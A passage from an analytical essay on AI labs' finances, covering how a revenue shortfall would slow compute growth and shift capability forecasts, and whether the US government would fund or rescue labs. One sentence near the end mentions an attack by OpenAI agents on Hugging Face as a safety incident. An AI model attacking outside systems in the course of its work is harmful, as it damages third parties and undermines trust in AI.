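Their version with staff can show what happens without that assumption. If labs added no compute but AI multiplied the effective amount of research labour tenfold every year, horizons would still double about once a year. That is much slower than today's doubling time of 3.6 months, but faster than the 19 months in the table's flat-spending row.

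The same equation gives some reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of the recent acceleration. With compute growing 4x a year, research labour would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year to produce a doubling time of 3.6 months. AI may have multiplied researchers' output many times over, but probably not by that much each year, so new training methods probably explain part of the acceleration.

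Whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed compute depends on a feedback loop that Davidson breaks into three steps. Better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson finds strong new evidence for the first step in METR's report on Anthropic and slight evidence for the third.

A shortage of chips would matter at the middle step. However many good ideas AI researchers have, they still have to test them, and each test needs chips. Running the AI researchers also takes chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. Davidson rejects the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps by itself, because Anthropic's progress doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. That doesn't rule out the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some methods may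 also work only at very large scale, so a lab whose training runs stopped growing might never discover them.

METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. No lab has tried to sustain its progress on fixed compute. Anthropic's acceleration happened while its supply of chips was growing quickly, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers could do if the supply stopped growing. For now, AI-run research is a good reason to think delays would be shorter than the table gives, but not that they would disappear.

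### What a shortfall would reveal

All these delays come from having fewer chips. A revenue shortfall could also lead forecasters to push back their dates by showing that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. The later dates would then correct forecasts that had been too early, without any slowdown in progress itself.

There are already signs of such a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In September, the extrapolated frontier was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's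 comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has published less data and may be ahead.

A gap this large would push back the date and lengthen the delay from slower compute growth. If doing a month of real work required a benchmark horizon of 33 times 167 hours, that milestone would be 7.7 doublings away instead of 2.6. At today's pace, models would reach it in early 2029 instead of September 2027, and slowing compute growth to 2x would delay it by 28 months instead of 9.5.

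A revenue shortfall can delay a forecast more by suggesting that AI is progressing slowly than by reducing the number of chips labs can buy. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will be able to do month-long real projects in 2028 or in 2032, so the average forecast is 2030. Revenue then falls 20% short of plan, which the forecaster considers twice as likely if the later date is right. The odds become two to one in favour of 2032, and the average forecast moves back by eight months. That is several times the delay from cutting OpenAI's 2027 compute spending by $12.5 billion, and the forecast would move back by the same amount even if another source replaced all the lost revenue.

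A revenue shortfall should change forecasts more or less depending on its cause. If lenders withdrew while customers kept buying, labs would lose compute, but forecasters would learn little about the models. If customers at every lab tried agents on real work and then stopped paying for them, that would be strong evidence that the useful horizon was short, even before anyone cancelled chip orders. OpenAI's stall this autumn is only weak evidence of this, because it followed a disappointing model and sharp price cuts, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was still growing at the end of October.

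## Would governments fill the gap?

How much a government would have to pay depends on what it wanted to save. It could keep one lab's research going, cover all of one lab's losses, or sustain data-centre spending across the industry. OpenAI, for example, will probably spend about $25 billion on research compute in 2026 and burn $45 billion in cash. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan about $730 billion of capital expenditure.

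Supporters of a large American AI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and that NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% during Apollo. In the 2025 economy, those shares equal $122 billion and $244 billion a year. The American defence budget for fiscal 2026 was roughly $1 trillion.

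| Gap in 2026 | Amount | Share of GDP | Against Manhattan Project's peak | Against NASA's peak | Against defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute | about $25bn | 0.08% | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's cash burn | $45bn | 0.15% | 37% | 18% | 4.5% |
| Four largest companies' capex | about $730bn | 2.4% | 6 times | 3 times | 73% |

The US government could afford to replace OpenAI's research budget, or even its whole cash burn, for several years. It could not easily replace the industry's capex, but it would not have to replace all of it, because the four companies pay for most of it from their own cash and spend part of it abroad or on things other than AI. If capex fell by a quarter, the shortfall would be about $180 billion a year, halfway between the two historical peaks.

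The historical figures depend on which spending is counted and how it is converted to today's money. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, half of Berg and Ho's figure, which covers all of NASA. It also gives total costs in 2008 dollars of $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo. Consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so the Manhattan Project cost roughly $33 billion in today's money, less than OpenAI expects to burn this year. The same shares of today's GDP would be much larger sums, because the economy has grown far faster than prices.

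### How much could a national project add?

Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that pools private computing, and that spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They assume ample money and political support, and ask how large a training run it could complete by the end of 2027. If it spent $244 billion a year for three years and then used all its chips for 100 days:

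operations = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244bn × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

This estimate assumes that hardware takes 80% of the money and that each year's chips do 30% more work per dollar than the previous year's. A dollar's worth of H100 chips can perform 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at peak speed, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The estimate also assumes that the chips run at 40% of peak speed and that lower-precision arithmetic doubles their speed.

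A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 took, and think a project could reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, though, and engineers need time to test each increase in scale.

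Private spending has since overtaken this estimate. The four largest companies will together spend three times $244 billion this year, so a government that matched NASA's peak would add only a third to that total. It could do more by pooling chips that companies already have, which Berg and Ho think would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, this would make time horizons about twice as long if only training compute grew, or four times as long if compute for experiments grew too. At today's pace, labs would make the same progress on their own in about four to seven months. Pooling would also take chips away from paying customers, which would cut the labs' revenue further.

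### The government's tools

Each way of stepping in needs a different legal authority. Some have worked within days, while others took years.

| Tool | Legal basis | Precedent | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase | Procurement law, plus money from Congress | Pfizer's Covid vaccine, 2020 | About two months from the programme's launch to the order |
| Loan guarantee | A lending programme authorized by Congress | Solyndra, a solar-panel maker, 2009 | Four years from the law to the first guarantee |
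| Equity stake | A new law, or terms attached to existing grants | Bank rescues, 2008 | 25 days from the law to the first share purchases |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | General Motors' ventilators, 2020 | 12 days from the president's order to a contract |
| Public laboratory | A law to create it and annual funding | NASA, 1958 | A year from the Soviet Sputnik launch to NASA's opening |
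| Nationalization | A new law, with compensation for owners | Control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Less than six weeks from the law to the takeover |

Advance purchases would look least like a rescue, because the government gets something in return. The US government ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion almost five months before regulators authorized the vaccine. But Pfizer would receive the money only on delivery, so a lab with a similar contract might have to borrow against it. An agency also can't commit money that Congress has not provided. An order of $25 billion would be about nine times what the government commits each year under all federal contracts that mention AI.

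Loan guarantees go further for the same budget, because Congress has to set aside only the expected loss:

budget cost = debt guaranteed × chance of default × share of the debt lost

A government guarantee of $250 billion of data-centre debt would match the amount Nvidia was reportedly considering for OpenAI. If the debt had a 20% chance of default and 60% of it would be lost in a default, the budget cost would be $30 billion, but taxpayers would lose $150 billion if the default happened. The Energy Department's existing loan programmes cover energy projects, so a guarantee for chips would probably need a new law. Solyndra, the first company to get a guarantee under one of those programmes, went bankrupt two years later.

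An equity stake helps a lab only if the government pays for it. At OpenAI's current valuation, 5% of the company would cost $62.5 billion, enough to cover nearly 17 months of its cash burn. But OpenAI reportedly offered to give the US government 5%, which would bring the company no money. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares, wouldn't bring them money either. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that plan with Trump's interest in stakes.

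Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the administration has often taken shares in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition, as it did with Intel. Frontier labs have no comparable grants to convert, so the administration would need another source of money. The Miami Herald reports that it is still unclear how the government would acquire the shares.

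The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and suggest using it to get power equipment for a national project. This priority is most useful when equipment is scarce. In an AI downturn, chips would be plentiful and money scarce, so it would be worth much less. The act also allows loans and purchases, but those depend on funding from Congress.

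A public laboratory would be slow to replace a private one. NASA opened quickly because it absorbed an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff, but still took almost 11 years to reach the Moon. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and scientists, but the government would have to recruit frontier AI researchers from companies that pay far more.

Nationalization faces the highest legal barrier. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, and at OpenAI's current valuation and Anthropic's IPO price, the two companies would cost $2.75 trillion, nearly three times the defence budget. A crash would lower the price, but Trump has ruled out nationalizing the labs, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*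 (Stan, 2026).

### Industries that did and didn't get help

Government money can take years to arrive even after Congress passes a law. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, but the Commerce Department did not finalize TSMC's $6.6 billion award until November 2024, 27 months later. OpenAI's cash would last about as long if its current revenue shortfall continued and it neither cut costs nor raised new money. A lab that sought help when its sales first fell short could run out of cash just as a similar programme began paying out.

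The rescues of 2008 were much faster because the financial system was failing. The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion for a stake of almost 80%. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund less than three weeks later. When the Senate blocked separate help for carmakers in December, President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from that fund. General Motors still went bankrupt in 2009, its shareholders lost almost everything, and the Treasury received 61% of the new company.

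A lab would find it harder to get such help today. The 2008 fund has closed, and a 2010 law stops the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to rescue a single company. The Fed can still lend through a programme open to many companies.

The telecom bust of 2001 may be a closer precedent. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Global Crossing, WorldCom and many smaller companies went bankrupt, and most got no rescue. Their networks kept running under new owners. ST Telemedia, owned by Singapore's Temasek, led the purchase of Global Crossing and paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company, which had listed $22.4 billion of assets when it failed.

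Airlines did get help in 2001, with $5 billion in grants and access to $10 billion in loan guarantees eleven days after the September 11 attacks. But they could blame their losses on an attack. A lab that bought too many chips would look more like the telecom companies, which had chosen to overbuild.

Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts AI infrastructure spending at 1.6% of GDP, already above telecom's peak of 1.2%. A buyer who waited for AI assets to become cheap would also get less use out of them than a buyer of cheap telecom assets. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, whereas lenders expect AI chips to lose their value in about six years.

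### The "backstop" and what officials have said since

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. Marcus quotes her as calling AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioning competition with China. She withdrew the idea the same day. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

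The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres (Futurism, *No Bailouts*). Sacks also said that other American labs could replace one that failed. On November 7, officials told Bloomberg that the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

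OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help in October 2025, when it urged the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. If the credit covered the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, it would be worth about $13 billion. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites OpenAI's direct approach to the administration as a reason to seek assurances despite Friar's retraction.

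Since then, the administration has shown more interest in sharing the labs' profits than in covering their losses. Trump said in June 2026 that giving the public a partnership in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". In July, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the government was asking all the large AI companies how they could share their gains with Americans. 杨 reports in *哈塞特：美国政府正和大型AI公司对话，探讨如何分享收益* that Hassett attributed the Intel stake to special circumstances and left open how often the government would repeat it. When asked in late September about taking shares in the labs, Trump replied, "I might." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

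OpenAI may have made its 5% offer for other reasons. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby raise the possibility that Altman wanted to win over the public, befriend Trump or secure government contracts. A government with $62.5 billion of OpenAI's shares would also have more to lose if the company failed, which could make a later rescue more likely.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been less accommodating. In September he refused to protect labs from legal liability for harm their models cause, and said they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He was talking about safety, not money, but a Treasury that holds labs responsible for their risks would find it awkward to pay for their losses.

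Democrats have opposed a bailout more directly. In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI under what circumstances it would seek one (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). In late October, House Democrats proposed a nonbinding resolution against rescuing AI companies or the financial institutions exposed to them (Luckey, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, 2026). In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Schiff called on Congress to rule out a bailout before investors came to count on one.

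Such promises matter because expected rescues change how lenders behave. Investors already accept a lower rate on the part of Anthropic's chip debt that a supplier guarantees. If they thought Washington would step in, they might accept lower rates from other AI companies and finance riskier projects. But promises made before a crisis are easy to break. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down the bank rescue. Share prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

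### When would a rescue be likely?

Rivalry with China is the most common argument for intervention. Trump told TIME (2026) that the United States was "winning against the world by a lot" in AI and that he wanted to keep winning. Chinese models trail by so little that a modest American slowdown could erase the lead. But Chinese labs partly follow American methods, so slower American progress would probably slow them too.

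*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that fear of China and the military importance of AI would push the US government towards a government AI project around 2026 or 2027. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a LessWrong post, disputes this, but one commenter on the post defends the comparison with nuclear weapons because huge training clusters, like uranium enrichment plants, are hard to build and easy to monitor. That makes government control more practical, but it doesn't require the government to pay for the clusters. So far the US government has mostly relied on private money and imposed restrictions when it wanted control.

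Military and cyber uses give the government a more immediate interest. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that financial institutions had warned Bessent that advanced models could leave critical systems vulnerable, including those the Federal Reserve uses to move money. The government would want the strongest models so that it could find such weaknesses before attackers do. It could buy them from whichever lab survived, which would cost far less than covering the industry's losses.

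Financial contagion is the strongest argument for acting quickly, but it mainly supports helping lenders. In a letter to Bessent, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned that AI companies were turning to "complex and opaque debt markets" to borrow huge sums. Schiff adds that banks, insurers and pension funds are exposed, often through companies that hide who bears the risk. But a lab has no depositors who can start a run. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in TechStory, says that AI companies are "not banks" and "not too big to fail". Albergotti (2025) makes the same distinction in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*.

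When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected its depositors, but its shareholders lost their investment. After an AI crash, a similar rescue could save a pension fund that had lent money for chips, yet not pay for another training run.

The federal deficit is a weak objection to helping one lab, since covering OpenAI's entire cash burn would add little more than 2% to a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year. Public hostility is a stronger objection. Stan reports that TIME cited a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Lichtenberg describes anger at AI companies among Trump's supporters, so neither party could easily win its voters' support for a rescue. Safety incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, make that support even harder to win. Roytburg (2026) also notes that the boom's original bargain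 was for private investors to take the risk.

The strength of the case for a rescue depends on the cause of the shortfall. If one lab's models disappoint, the case is weak. Customers can move to a rival, which preserves America's lead over China, and private buyers can pick up the failed lab's chips and staff. OpenAI's failure would badly hurt suppliers such as Oracle, but the government could let them go through bankruptcy while their data centres kept running.

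Price competition gives the government little reason to pay either, because cheap AI benefits American businesses and voters. If Chinese open-weight models were driving prices down, the government would have more reason to act, but it could restrict those models at almost no cost to the budget. Restrictions would help labs' revenue only if customers switched back to the labs' models instead of to American open-weight ones.

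A credit shock is the most likely cause of a large government intervention. If customers were still buying but lenders had stopped lending, the government could argue that it was fixing a temporary problem in financial markets. Guarantees would appear to cost little, and the Federal Reserve could lend broadly. Even then, most of the help would probably go to banks, cloud companies and data-centre owners. Labs would benefit indirectly if their suppliers could finish construction.

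If customers everywhere stopped paying for AI, the financial damage would be greater, but the strategic argument for state funding would be weaker because the technology would look less useful. The government would have good reason to limit a recession but much less reason to restore AI spending to its old level. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) supports federal action for workers, retirees and low-income communities but not for AI companies.

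Government funding would do little to end a pause caused by legal or safety problems. Labs might instead ask for a limit on their liability, like the one Congress gave nuclear power companies in 1957. Bessent has rejected that idea, and another serious incident would make it harder to accept. But if a pause left China ahead, the government might relax its own restrictions instead of spending anything.

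In most of these cases, governments are more likely to provide quiet support than an official rescue. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists measures that already help the industry, including tax credits, faster government adoption and sales deals with other countries. The government could expand these measures without calling them a bailout. The expanded measures could cover part of one lab's research budget but would be too small to replace a quarter of the industry's capex.

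### What state money could change

Government funding could restore a lab's research budget and still leave less compute for general research. Suppose a shortfall would cut a lab's research compute from $25 billion to $20 billion. The government pays the missing $5 billion but reserves $8 billion of compute for classified military work. General research then gets $17 billion, less than the $20 billion it would have had without the government's money. The loss would be smaller if the military work also improved the lab's other models, as work on cybersecurity might.

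The government could also set conditions on how a lab sells or runs its models, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. According to Quartz, Sanders's plan would give the government votes and board seats along with its shares. It could then slow a lab down for safety reasons or speed it up to compete with China, and a new president could reverse either policy.

The US government can restrict AI labs without funding them. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company responded by shutting off all public access to them, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios (2026) notes that the government usually treats only companies belonging to foreign adversaries this way. A lab that relied on federal money would be less able to resist the next restriction.

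Secrecy could slow research too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and a government that paid for research would want to protect it. But security clearances can take months, and many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens who might not get them. Researchers who can't discuss their work with other teams may repeat each other's mistakes. Secrecy would also slow Chinese labs if it stopped them from copying American methods, so the United States could keep its lead while progress slowed everywhere.

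A lab would also lose customers if it kept new models secret. Anthropic earned at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter from models less than six months old. If the government held back every new model for six months, Anthropic could keep some of those sales by offering older models, but customers could leave for a rival that was still selling its latest ones. At the third-quarter rate, the revenue at risk is about $54 billion a year, more than OpenAI expects to burn in cash in 2026.
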